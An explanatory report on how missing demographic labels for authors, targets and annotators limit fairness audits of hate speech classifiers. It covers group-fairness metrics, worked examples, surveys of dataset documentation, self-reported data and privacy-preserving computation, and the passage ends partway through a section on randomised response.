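# Missing demographic labels in text datasets: how they limit bias audits and bias reduction

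## What a fairness audit needs, and whose attributes are missing

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories. Social media companies use classifiers to flag hateful posts, which may then be removed, either immediately or after a human moderator reviews them. In a fairness audit, an auditor checks whether a classifier makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age, religion or disability on which the law or widely shared moral opinion rules out discrimination. The auditor needs group labels, which are entries in the dataset that record each person's protected attribute. Most text datasets don't have these labels for the people who wrote the texts.

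Hate speech classifiers make enough mistakes that it matters whom those mistakes affect. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, which trained native speakers had labeled. No cutoff on any classifier's score caught most of the hate without also flagging many harmless posts, many of them rude or profane but not attacks on a protected group. Companies are nonetheless using software for more of their moderation. In November 2026, Meta said that its newest AI moderation systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers "on average", as quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, but that average doesn't show whom the remaining mistakes affect.

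### Authors, targets and annotators

Every labelled post has an author, an annotator who labelled it as hateful or not, and usually a target, whom the post is about. An auditor who knows the authors' attributes can examine whose harmless posts the classifier takes down. With the targets' attributes, the auditor can examine which groups the classifier fails to protect, or which groups nobody can mention without triggering it. Annotators' attributes are needed to examine whose judgement the classifier has learned to reproduce.

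A dataset can have one of these and lack the others. The Wikipedia Talk corpus, a much-used comment collection, describes its annotators but not the comments' authors, as Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. The dataset behind *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) covers annotators and targets. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators recorded which group each hateful tweet attacked, but to find out where the tweets' authors were, the researchers had to rely on profile locations, which only about a quarter of users give. Many of the test sets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* consist of sentence pairs that differ only in the identity mentioned, such as "the Black man" and "the White man". They measure how a model reacts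 to the people mentioned in a text, so a model could pass all of them and still flag Black authors' posts twice as often as anyone else's.

Author attributes also matter because they sometimes determine whether a flag was a mistake. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have partly reclaimed, meaning that members use them among themselves in pride or camaraderie. The researchers recruited annotators from those communities but did not know who had written the 300 posts. They therefore asked each annotator whether a moderation system should report a post, first supposing that its author belonged to the relevant community and then supposing that the author did not.

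The annotators' answers changed depending on whether they supposed the author was Black. The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that many platforms have used. For posts with the n-word, the score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.42 when the supposed author was Black and 0.14 when the supposed author was not. The service therefore scored these posts roughly as the annotators did when they supposed the author was not Black. Six people annotated the n-word posts, and their agreement was little better than chance, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the difference between them is large.

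Perspective API is being phased out and platforms are turning to large language models with written policies, but the problem remains. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran eight such systems on the same posts and found that all of them failed most on language reclaimed within Black communities. If a dataset of such posts lacks author attributes, auditors can't sort the results by group, and annotators lack some of the information they need to judge which results are errors.

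### Measures of group fairness

Group fairness standards compare a statistic, such as an error rate, across groups. Three of them appear throughout the literature. In the notation below, *Y* is a post's true label (1 if hateful, 0 if harmless), *Ŷ* is the classifier's prediction (1 if it flags the post), *A* is the author's group, and the vertical bar means "among posts for which".

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of posts from each group:

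Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. Parity holds even if a classifier flags the right posts in one group and posts at random in the other, provided the totals match. And if one group really does post more hate, parity rules out a classifier that makes no mistakes. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only posts for which the truth is the same:

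Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

For y = 0, each side is the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags. For y = 1, each side is the true positive rate, the share of hateful posts that it catches. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who merit the good outcome. In moderation, the good outcome is that the post stays up, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates across groups.

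Worst-group accuracy drops the comparison and reports how the classifier does on the group it serves least well:

min over g of Pr(Ŷ = Y | A = g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define groups more finely, by combining the attribute with the true label. Harmless posts by group A then form a separate group, and accuracy on that group is one minus its false positive rate. They also show that average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some groups. A standard network trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 41.1% of the time on its worst combination of hair colour and gender. On a text task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 82.5% overall and 65.7% on the worst group.

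The author's group appears in all three formulas. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes measures of this kind as assuming complete demographic information at both training and evaluation.

### A thousand harmless posts

Suppose a classifier has processed 1,000 harmless posts. Group A wrote 200 of them and the classifier flagged 40, a false positive rate of 20%. Group B wrote 800 and the classifier flagged 80, a rate of 10%. The gap is 10 percentage points, and a harmless post from group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one from group B.

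An auditor without group labels sees 120 flags on 1,000 posts, or 12%. Very different states of affairs produce that figure:

| | Group A (200 posts) | Group B (800 posts) | Overall | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case described | 40 flagged (20%) | 80 flagged (10%) | 12% | 10 points |
| No gap | 24 flagged (12%) | 96 flagged (12%) | 12% | 0 |
| Gap reversed | 8 flagged (4%) | 112 flagged (14%) | 12% | −10 points |

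The overall false positive rate (FPR) is a weighted average of the two groups' rates. If group A wrote a fifth of the posts, then 0.12 = 0.2 × FPR(A) + 0.8 × FPR(B), which is one equation with two unknowns. Even an auditor who knew group A's share could therefore conclude only that the gap, FPR(A) − FPR(B), lies between −15 points (all 120 flags on group B) and +60 points (all 120 on group A).

The overall figure can also improve while the gap between groups widens. Suppose a new version of the classifier flags 104 of the harmless posts instead of 120, about 13% fewer. If all 16 of the posts no longer flagged belong to group B, its rate falls to 8% while group A's stays at 20%, and the gap grows to 12 points. Published research often reports little beyond overall figures. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, of which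 only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

With labels the calculation is trivial. Huang and colleagues use a version that extends to any number of groups, adding up the distance of each group's rate from the overall rate:

FPED = Σ over d of | FPR(d) − FPR |

Here the sum is 8 points for group A plus 2 for group B. With two groups, the sum always equals the gap between them, because the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates. The auditor needs many labels, particularly for the smaller group. With all 1,000 posts labelled, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 6 points. If only a random tenth are labelled, about 20 posts by group A and 80 by group B, the margin is about 19 points, and the auditor can no longer tell the first row of the table from the second.

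### Where the labels enter

Developers need group labels to measure the gap and also to reduce it. They can reduce it during or after training.

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, loss being a numerical penalty for errors. A group that supplies a fifth of the posts supplies a fifth of the average, and a model can do well by neglecting it. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

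min over models of ( max over g of the average loss on group g )

The method needs the text, true label and group of each training example. At first it did not help large networks, which can fit their training data perfectly. These networks drove the training loss of every group to nearly zero but still failed on new examples from the rare groups. The method worked once a heavy penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks. The finished model does not need to be given the group of a new example.

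Hardt and colleagues leave training unchanged and adjust the classifier's decisions. Most classifiers produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a cutoff. In the example, the developer could raise the cutoff for group A until its false positive rate fell to 10%. The classifier would then miss more of group A's hateful posts, which is why full equalized odds may require choosing at random between two cutoffs for some posts. The adjustment requires group labels both to find the cutoffs and to know which cutoff applies to each new post. A company with labels for only a single research sample could therefore train with the first method but not deploy the second.

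The remaining use of group labels, choosing between trained models, attracts less notice. Developers usually train many models with different settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), like much related work, chooses settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels even if training did not. This choice can matter more than the training method. Among Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour models with early stopping, the standard one scored 94.6% on average and 25.0% on its worst group, while the one trained on group losses scored 91.8% and 88.3%. A developer who could see only the averages would pick the standard model.

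### Why leaving the attribute out does not make a model fair

A classifier that has never received anyone's race can still treat people differently by race, because other features of the data can predict it. Hardt and colleagues call these features "redundant encodings" of the protected attribute. Because of them, they reject "fairness through unawareness", the idea that deleting the attribute from the data is enough to prevent such treatment.

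The words in a text can reveal something about its author's demographic group. Huang and colleagues trained simple models to guess an author's age, gender, race and country from English tweets in hate speech datasets, and the models did better than chance, most clearly for age. The group labels came from profile photos and stated locations, so the exact success rates are uncertain. Suppose members of group A use certain words more often, and annotators tend to mark posts with those words as hateful. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found annotators had this tendency with African American English. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels gives those words a high score, so it flags harmless posts by group A more often, even though it was never told who belonged to group A.

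Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, found something similar using real group labels. Their data were 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had stated their age, race, income and other attributes in a survey. Three language models repeatedly picked 10 posts out of 100 to recommend, at first from the text alone. On average, the share of posts by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among rejected ones. The share by Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Topic explains part of this, because the models favoured news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of the posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of those by the youngest. When the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, most of the demographic differences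 shrank but did not disappear. When the models already had the text and engagement figures, adding the authors' attributes changed little.

A model can favour some groups without guessing who is writing, if it favours certain topics and styles. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models guess authors' ages, treats it as well established that language models can infer author attributes from text. Pagan and colleagues found little sign of this for single posts: one of their models did about as well as always naming the most common category, and the other two mostly refused to guess. They caution that a model may use information it does not report. The effects they measured may differ in size for a hate speech classifier, because recommending posts is a different task from removing them and the survey sample was older and more centrist than Twitter's users.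 But any system that takes text as input could treat groups unequally because of their wording. From the posts alone, the models would have appeared unaffected by demographics; the researchers could see the skew only because the posts' authors had answered a survey.

People who lack demographic labels have responded in four ways. They ask authors for their attributes, infer the attributes from proxies such as names or photos, test how the classifier reacts to changes in the text instead of grouping authors, or train models to treat groups more equally without using group labels. The choice among these depends largely on three disputed questions: whether inferred labels produce the same measured gap between groups as people's own answers would, whether privacy law and the danger to people whose answers are recorded rule out collecting them, and whether bias reduction helps the people it is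 meant to help when their group membership is missing or guessed.

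## How often text datasets record demographics, and why most do not

Researchers have counted what hate speech datasets record about annotators and about targets, but apparently nobody has counted what they record about authors. The largest count for annotators is by Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, who went through 135 datasets in 36 languages. For 78 of the datasets (58%) they found no information about the annotators' demographics. For the others they found the following:

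| Annotator attribute | Datasets reporting it | Share of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 33 | 24% |
| Gender | 33 | 24% |
| Language | 32 | 24% |
| Education | 18 or 27 (the survey gives both figures) | 13% or 20% |
| Nationality or other location | 18 | 13% |
| Race or ethnicity | 16 | 12% |
| Occupation, income or similar | 10 | 7% |
| Sexual orientation | 6 | 4% |
| Political leaning | 3 | 2% |

These figures are rough. The 78 datasets include the Wikipedia Talk corpus, which does describe its annotators, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, whose annotators' age, race, gender and politics are among the data used in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). The survey probably reflects what the papers mention, and some papers mention less than the data files contain. The standard for reporting is also loose, since a dataset counts as reporting age if its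 paper gives the age range of the annotators as a group, even if nobody can tell which annotator supplied which label. Where researchers do have individual attributes, *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) describes them as often "coarse and incomplete".

In *HATEPRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) checked 38 dataset papers against a list of 34 questions. Six are about whether the paper gives the annotators' age, gender, religion, race, education and language proficiency. Others are about whether the paper specifies the target groups and whether the annotators were representative of them. No question is about who wrote the posts, which suggests that even researchers who study documentation don't expect to find that information.

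### Targets on paper and targets in the data

Labels for targets are more common, but less reliable than they seem. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets from papers published up to March 2022. The papers named at least one target group for 314 of the datasets (64%), most often groups defined by race, gender or religion, and rarely groups defined by age, disability or class. The curators of the other 36% treated hate as having no particular target.

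Yu and colleagues closely examined 15 widely cited English hate speech datasets. In seven of them, the curators defined hate by reference to certain groups but never recorded which group a post attacked. Often the annotators had read about the groups in their instructions but labelled only whether a post was hateful. Only three datasets had labels for exactly the groups their curators had defined.

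The researchers then searched the hateful posts in these datasets for a list of identity terms. In datasets whose curators had declared their targets, a single undeclared category accounted for up to 16% of the hateful posts. A classifier trained on such data to detect hatred of women, for example, might in practice react to criticism of left-wing politics if the two often occur together in the training posts. The search method was crude. When the researchers checked 33 matches by hand, the term list had identified the right target in 21. They did not measure how many targets it missed, so the 16% is better evidence that mismatches between declared and actual targets exist than of their size.

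Even accurate target labels may be too few to use. *PersonaHate* (2026) compares several standard datasets. The Davidson corpus, a widely used collection of tweets, has no target labels. HateXplain has them, but its three most frequent groups make up 44.4% of the labelled posts, while its ten least frequent make up 2.7% in total, an average of under 0.3% each. This leaves an auditor very little data for estimating error rates for those ten groups.

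### What the datasets record about authors

There is less evidence about authors, but all of it suggests that demographic labels for them are rare. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, wrote that it was "very rare" to find a detailed description of the people whose language a dataset contains. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and found that the English ones systematically lacked information on where the posts and the annotators came from. Country is about the easiest attribute to find, because some users publish it, so race and religion are unlikely to be recorded more often. Huang and colleagues' Twitter corpus has author labels, but they are inferred.

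Most of the causes are practical, and they build on one another from the moment someone collects a post.

### Collection

According to Wang and colleagues, the curators of 73 of the 135 hate speech datasets searched for keywords or hashtags. Curators collected posts from particular pages, forums or accounts for 26 datasets and from particular users for 25, and some used more than one method. Twitter was the source for 70 datasets. A keyword search returns the text, an identifier and whatever the user has chosen to make public, but not the author's race, religion or disability, because a post has no field for them.

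Platforms often don't have users' demographic information either. Of the 14 platforms that Rizwan and colleagues examined, nine let people open accounts under an invented name and only three verified users' ages. Location coverage is only slightly better. Tonneau and colleagues cite Twitter's estimate that 1 to 2% of tweets carry geographic coordinates, and some of the locations people give in their profiles, such as "Planet Earth", are too vague to use.

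The curators also had little reason to collect demographic information. The most common purpose Wang and colleagues identified was supporting automation or model development, and training a classifier requires only texts and labels for whether they are hateful. Yu and colleagues suspect that so many curators skipped even target labels because of cost, although an annotator can usually supply these by reading the post. An author's attributes are much harder to establish because the post may contain no sign of them.

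### Release

Before publishing a dataset, curators usually remove what could identify the authors. Anonymisation was by far the most common ethical topic in the papers that Wang and colleagues read. Some curators publish only the identifier of each post, so anyone who wants the text must fetch it from the platform and cannot get posts that their authors have since deleted. Others publish the text without user names or other identifying details.

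Releasing only identifiers or only text protects authors but makes a later audit harder. An auditor who has only identifiers can look up the authors who are still there, but loses more of the dataset over time. Releasing only the text keeps the dataset complete, but the auditor then cannot trace the authors. Curators also tend to withhold the little demographic information they did collect. Tonneau and colleagues note that public hate speech datasets usually omit coordinates and profile locations for privacy reasons.

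### Linking posts to authors later

Tonneau and colleagues tried to recover one attribute, the country of each post's author, for Twitter datasets in three languages. They collected post identifiers where these were public and asked the datasets' curators for the rest. They then used Twitter's data service to look up any location attached to the post or its author, and converted that location into a country.

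| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter datasets with identifiers obtained | 9 of 15 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 6 |
| Tweets with identifiers | 155,974 | 456,892 | 24,752 |
| Tweets with some location information | 64,057 | 251,178 | 14,684 |
| Tweets with an inferred country | 50,116 | 247,408 | 13,273 |
| Share of all posts in the surveyed datasets | 8% | 52% | 27% |

In a hand check of 50 locations per language, the countries that the method inferred from profiles were correct 92 to 96% of the time. But for English, the language with the most datasets, the researchers could identify a country for only one post in twelve. They lost some posts because they could not get identifiers from the curators, and others because users had given no location or the posts were no longer available. The remaining users are not a random sample. People who publish their location may differ from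 people who don't, and people whose posts break a platform's rules are presumably more likely to have lost their accounts.

Limited access to datasets and platforms causes further losses. Yu and colleagues found that only 251 of their 492 datasets were publicly available, even counting those that curators would send on request, and that the links to 21 of these no longer worked. They add that platforms' terms of use often keep researchers from putting their data in public repositories. A platform's official data service can also return only a small part of what once existed. For *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), a study of how well software can identify who wrote a text, the researchers collected discussions from Reddit. Adding the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, gave them up to 2,071% more threads than Reddit's service alone, or nearly 22 times as many. Such an archive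 can also hold posts that users have since deleted, so using it to fill the gaps may override their choice to delete, which releasing only post identifiers was meant to respect.

### Asking afterwards, and the risk to small groups

An auditor could ask the people who wrote the texts for their demographics. That requires working accounts, a platform that permits the messages, and replies from people who may be learning for the first time that a researcher has labelled their post as hateful. Surveying them would also normally need approval from an ethics committee, whereas collecting public text often involves no contact with anyone. Wang and colleagues found only 14 papers that mention having such approval or an exemption. Curators can avoid much of this difficulty by planning from the start to have writers report their own demographics, but most existing datasets were not planned this way.

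Labels can also expose the people they describe. Bender and Friedman warn that privacy may rule out publishing some attributes, "especially with small groups", and suggest asking people's permission and giving ranges instead of exact values. For example, the documentation of *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, shows that six of its ten annotators were British and the other four were Polish, Spanish, Argentinian and Irish. A colleague who knew the project could probably name the only Argentinian annotator.

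Post authors are more exposed than annotators because searching for a sentence from a post may lead to the author's account if the post is still online. A dataset that pairs the exact text of a post with its author's religion or sexual orientation may therefore reveal that attribute of an identifiable person. In some places the law restricts even collecting such data, and a careful curator would hesitate to collect it where the law allows it.

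### Data statements

Bender and Friedman proposed remedying the lack of documentation with a data statement, a structured description of a dataset modelled on the way psychologists and medical researchers report who took part in a study. Its writer explains why the curators chose the texts, which variety of which language they are in, and the circumstances in which people produced them. The statement should also give the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the "speakers", a term that includes writers, as well as how many different people there were and whether any had disordered speech. It should give similar details for annotators, along with their relevant training. Later papers that use the dataset should include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

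The two authors expected gaps, particularly for text from the web, and wanted curators to state them openly. They tried the format on an existing collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, writing the statement in conversation with the curators.

Researchers have partly adopted data statements. *The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte text collection for training language models, comes with both a data statement and a datasheet, a similar document for datasets of any kind. Its documentation describes data statements as well received among language researchers, though datasheets seemed to be more widely used. Among the papers that Wang and colleagues' appendix classifies by annotator demographics, about three quarters of the 13 from 2016 and 2017 reported none, compared with half of the 24 from 2023 onwards. This improvement is based on few papers and concerns only annotators, and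 nothing in the survey ties it to data statements.

In three hate speech datasets that describe their speakers, people working on the project wrote some or all of the texts. HateCheck consists of 3,901 short English texts that its creators wrote by hand or generated from templates. Its data statement can therefore identify the speakers as the researchers, chiefly the lead author, who worked at a UK university and was not a native speaker of English. It omits the researchers' age, gender and race, although it gives all three for the annotators. *Hatemoji* (2021), a dataset about hate expressed with emoji, describes its speakers more fully because the annotators wrote the entries, so the figures for annotators also apply to speakers. The statement for GAHD, a German dataset presented in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), also lists the annotators as the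 speakers for the examples they wrote. For examples translated from an earlier dataset, the reader has to consult that dataset's statement.

Wang and colleagues count only ten datasets out of 135 whose texts people wrote specifically for the dataset or generated synthetically. Such texts are of little use for comparing groups of authors, because an auditor has no second group to compare if one researcher wrote most of the test cases.

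A more basic limitation is that a data statement describes the speakers collectively, whereas an audit of authors needs a group label for each post. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmless posts, knowing group A's share was not enough to tell which group the classifier flagged more often. A data statement can help a developer notice that a dataset contains almost no writing by older people, for example, but it isn't enough to measure how a classifier treats them.

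### Datasets outside hate speech

Large text collections often lack author demographics. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of how language models handle grammatical constructions, uses two large English collections, COCA and EnCOW. According to its appendix, COCA is so large that its writers' demographics are not always available, and the demographics of writers in EnCOW, which comes from the web, are unclear.

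Some smaller collections do have demographic labels for individual writers. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for software that represents writing style, includes several. PASTEL contains about 8,000 five-sentence stories, labelled with their writers' age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics. Crowd workers wrote the stories for the project, so the researchers could ask them for these details directly. Another collection has about 2,500 English exam answers from some 1,200 students, labelled with each student's native language. The Blog Authorship Corpus is closer to ordinary online writing, but its labels in the benchmark cover only age and gender. None of these collections was built for moderation. An auditor could run a hate speech classifier on the PASTEL stories and compare false positive rates by ethnicity, but commissioned stories probably contain few of the reclaimed slurs and heated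 arguments that classifiers tend to get wrong.

Researchers who build speech datasets often record the speakers themselves, but even they report little demographic information other than gender, which they include fairly often. Of the nine voice datasets covered in *Right the docs* (2023), eight have some information on speakers' gender, one on age and none on educational attainment. Among 36 speech datasets on mental health and neurological disorders, 23 report the speakers' gender distribution, according to *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024). These counts don't show whether the speakers gave their own gender or someone else assigned it, which is one of the questions in the audit for *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026).

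Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies that researchers use to study gender bias in occupation prediction, takes its gender labels from the pronouns in each biography, so nobody was asked their gender. This takes little effort even for a large dataset, but it can only sort people into those referred to as "he" and those referred to as "she". The labels describe the subject of the text, who may not be its author. That suits occupation prediction, because the occupation being predicted is the subject's. The method would not work for most social media posts, because their authors usually refer to themselves as "I".

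## The case for asking people directly

The most direct way to learn someone's race, religion or sexual orientation is to ask. The answer is a self-report, a group label that people give themselves. Sexual orientation, gender identity and many disabilities have no reliable outward sign, and observers often misjudge traits that do have visible signs. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide for the US digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, cites healthcare research in which observers' records had error rates of up to 66% compared with people's own answers. It also reports that experts strongly recommend self-identified data for measuring disparities.

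Inferring group labels still requires some self-reports, because nothing else shows how often the inferences misstate how people identify. Meta paid a panel of users to state their race to test a method for estimating race from surnames and locations. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a similar method with LinkedIn members' own answers. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues) shows that a small set of self-reports can also put bounds on the error in a gap measured with inferred labels.

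The one exception is discrimination that depends on what people see. When a host turns down guests after looking at their photos, the relevant attribute is the race the host perceives. This exception matters less for a classifier that receives only text.

### Why companies seldom ask

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or knew the rules for using demographic data. Most worked at technology companies, and almost all called poor access to such data a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data generally had users' age and gender but rarely their race, partly because EU law gives race special protection.

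Displaying a question is easy, but users' reaction to it may do a company serious harm. One consultant doubted that any company would show a pop-up about gender identity to millions of existing users. Another interviewee's team asked users of a social media platform whether they would share more demographic information. The consensus was no, because users suspected that the company would use their answers to decide what to hide from them. An interviewee in healthcare, where patients share such details more readily, compared sharing them to donating blood. Andrus and colleagues suggest that other industries might get more answers if they also presented the request as a donation for a stated purpose.

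*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, based on a survey of 833 European job seekers about sharing sensitive data to check hiring software for bias. When participants ranked what mattered to them, they put risks first, such as the type of data and how well it would be protected, but the fairness goal and the payment counted for more when they chose between concrete scenarios. Requests for more data made them more willing to share, perhaps because they thought a fuller answer would contribute more. The choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what people would do if a platform asked for their data.

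### Four ways to collect the answers

A platform can survey its own users at little cost per person and link their answers to their accounts and posts. LinkedIn offers US members a voluntary survey through their account settings and occasional prompts, and YouTube has run one for its video creators. But LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for only about 6% of its US members, and Osoba and colleagues found that those who answer differ systematically from those who don't. A survey of current users also misses people whose accounts the platform has closed, who are especially important to a moderation audit.

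Researchers can work without the platform by recruiting people who fill in a questionnaire and donate their posts. The survey-linked tweets that Pagan and colleagues used show that such data can provide group labels for ordinary posts written before anyone thought of an audit. Researchers have to find the donors, explain the project and protect the data. Donation projects often tell volunteers too little about how their data will be used, according to He and colleagues. People with embarrassing posts may decline to take part or delete those posts first, and posts that the platform removed may be unavailable.

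Paying people to write new texts produces a self-report for every text, as with the PASTEL stories. But each text costs money, people who don't do such work are left out, and the writing may look little like an argument on social media. Payment can also cause offence. Bogen describes a contractor that offered Māori speakers $45 an hour for recordings in their language. Advocates of Māori control over data saw such offers as a new form of colonisation and wanted to build their own tools instead.

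The fourth option is for a trusted third party, such as a university or consumer group, to hold the labels. Bogen describes a proposal in which an insurer sends its customers to a consumer rights group, which records their demographics under a random identifier and tests the insurer's pricing model. A platform could also send authors to such a group. In a UK survey she cites, 65% of respondents said they would be comfortable sharing demographic data with a third party for this purpose. They trusted consumer rights organisations most and technology companies least. The job seekers in He and colleagues' survey also preferred research centres to companies.

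The third party needs secure systems and a contract that rules out other uses of the data. Andrus and colleagues point out that it would also take on hard decisions, including which groups to compare and what to do about any gap it finds. It would still lack demographic data on people who would rather not share it with any organisation.

Anyone who asks people for demographic information must also choose the answer options. One person interviewed by Andrus and colleagues worked with a gender field in which "unknown" covered both people who had declined to answer and people who had never filled it in. Finer categories describe people better but leave fewer people in each. Five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would be nearly empty in a typical survey.

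### How refusals can distort the gap

A low response rate does not by itself make the measured gap wrong. The danger arises when people's willingness to answer depends on how the classifier treated them. Take the earlier example of 1,000 harmless posts, and suppose that each has a different author:

| Who answers | Group A: flagged among those answering | Group B: flagged among those answering | Measured gap |
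|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 points |
| A quarter of group A, half of group B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 points |
| Half of all authors, but only a quarter of group A's flagged authors | 10 of 90 (11%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1 point |
| Half of all authors, but every flagged author in group A | 40 of 120 (33%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 23 points |

If group A answers less often than group B, the audit is less precise, but both groups' measured rates stay correct. If flagged authors in group A don't answer, perhaps because they no longer trust the platform, the measured gap between the groups almost vanishes. If anger makes them more likely to answer, the gap more than doubles.

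The auditor can detect part of this, because the platform knows which posts it flagged, including those by people who didn't answer. When group A's flagged authors answer less often, 10.2% of respondents' posts are flagged, compared with 13.7% of the rest. The auditor could then weight flagged respondents more heavily to match the overall rate of 12%. But this raises the measured gap only from 1.1 to 1.3 points, because the auditor can't tell from the data that flagged authors in group A refused more often than those in group B.

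LinkedIn ran into a similar problem. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct the survey results statistically for differences between members who answered and those who did not. The corrected results had the right direction but not the right size, and the correction would have had to be redone for every system tested, so they gave up the approach. Bogen adds that communities with bad experiences of official data collection may refuse or give false answers more often than others. Audits could therefore have the poorest data on the people with the most reason to want them.

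### Computing on answers that nobody can read

Some people refuse because they fear what will happen to their answers, and technical safeguards can remove part of the risk. One method splits each answer into two meaningless numbers. In the version that He and colleagues describe, *x* is a person's answer, say 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and *r* is a random number. The company and a trusted third party each keep one of these shares:

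c₁ = x + r

c₂ = x − r

If *r* comes from a wide enough range, neither share reveals much on its own. The two shares add up to 2*x* because the random numbers cancel, so the totals of many shares add up to twice the total of the answers. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged three authors whose answers are 1, 0 and 1, and the random numbers are 52, 17 and 80. The company holds 53, 17 and 81, which add up to 151. The third party holds −51, −17 and −79, which add up to −147. Without showing each other any individual shares, the two sides can add their totals to get 4, and half of that is 2, the number of wrongly flagged authors in group A.

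This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own data. In He and colleagues' scheme, the third party creates the shares, so it sees each answer at the start. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) applies the same idea to hiring software and compares the results with those of ordinary computation on synthetic data. It attributes the differences to rounding and other approximations and lists very small groups as an unsolved problem.

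Meta has tried asking Instagram users for their race. According to Bogen, who previously worked on some of Meta's fairness projects, an outside survey firm asked the question, and software then split the answers among several institutions so that none held a readable copy. In 2024, she described this as a pilot.

LinkedIn's system uses encryption, and both parties are teams inside the company. The testing team has the demographic data, and the product team has the results of the system under test, such as whether it made a mistake about each member. The calculation runs as follows:

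1. Each team encrypts its list of member IDs with its own key, and then each list gets a second layer of encryption with the other team's key. An ID with both layers looks the same whichever key came first, so the testing team can match the two lists without reading the product team's IDs. It then deletes the IDs.
2. The product team encrypts its results with a method that lets other people add the encrypted numbers, or multiply them by ordinary numbers, without decrypting them.
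3. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a given group, and adds up the products. It also adds up the probabilities, which gives the size of the group.
4. The testing team multiplies both sums by the same random number and returns them in encrypted form. The product team decrypts them and divides one by the other. The random number cancels, leaving only the group's average.

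With *v* for a member's result and *p* for the probability that the member belongs to the group, the product team learns only

group average = Σ (p × v) / Σ p

If every member had answered the survey, each *p* would be 1 or 0. Because so few have, LinkedIn combines the answers with probabilities inferred from surnames and locations. Its system therefore shows how to protect self-reports, but not that self-reports alone are enough for an audit.

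### Adding noise, and what it costs small groups

Encryption hides the answers during the calculation, but the results may still reveal a person's answer. If the total for group A rises by one after a single person joins the survey, anyone who sees both totals knows that person's answer. Randomised response guards against this by making each answer unreliable.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they belong to group A. Each person privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, that tells them to answer truthfully with probability 0.75 and to give the opposite answer otherwise. If *s* is the true share of people in group A, the expected share of yes answers is 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s), or 0.25 + 0.5s. If 35% say yes, then

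s = (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20

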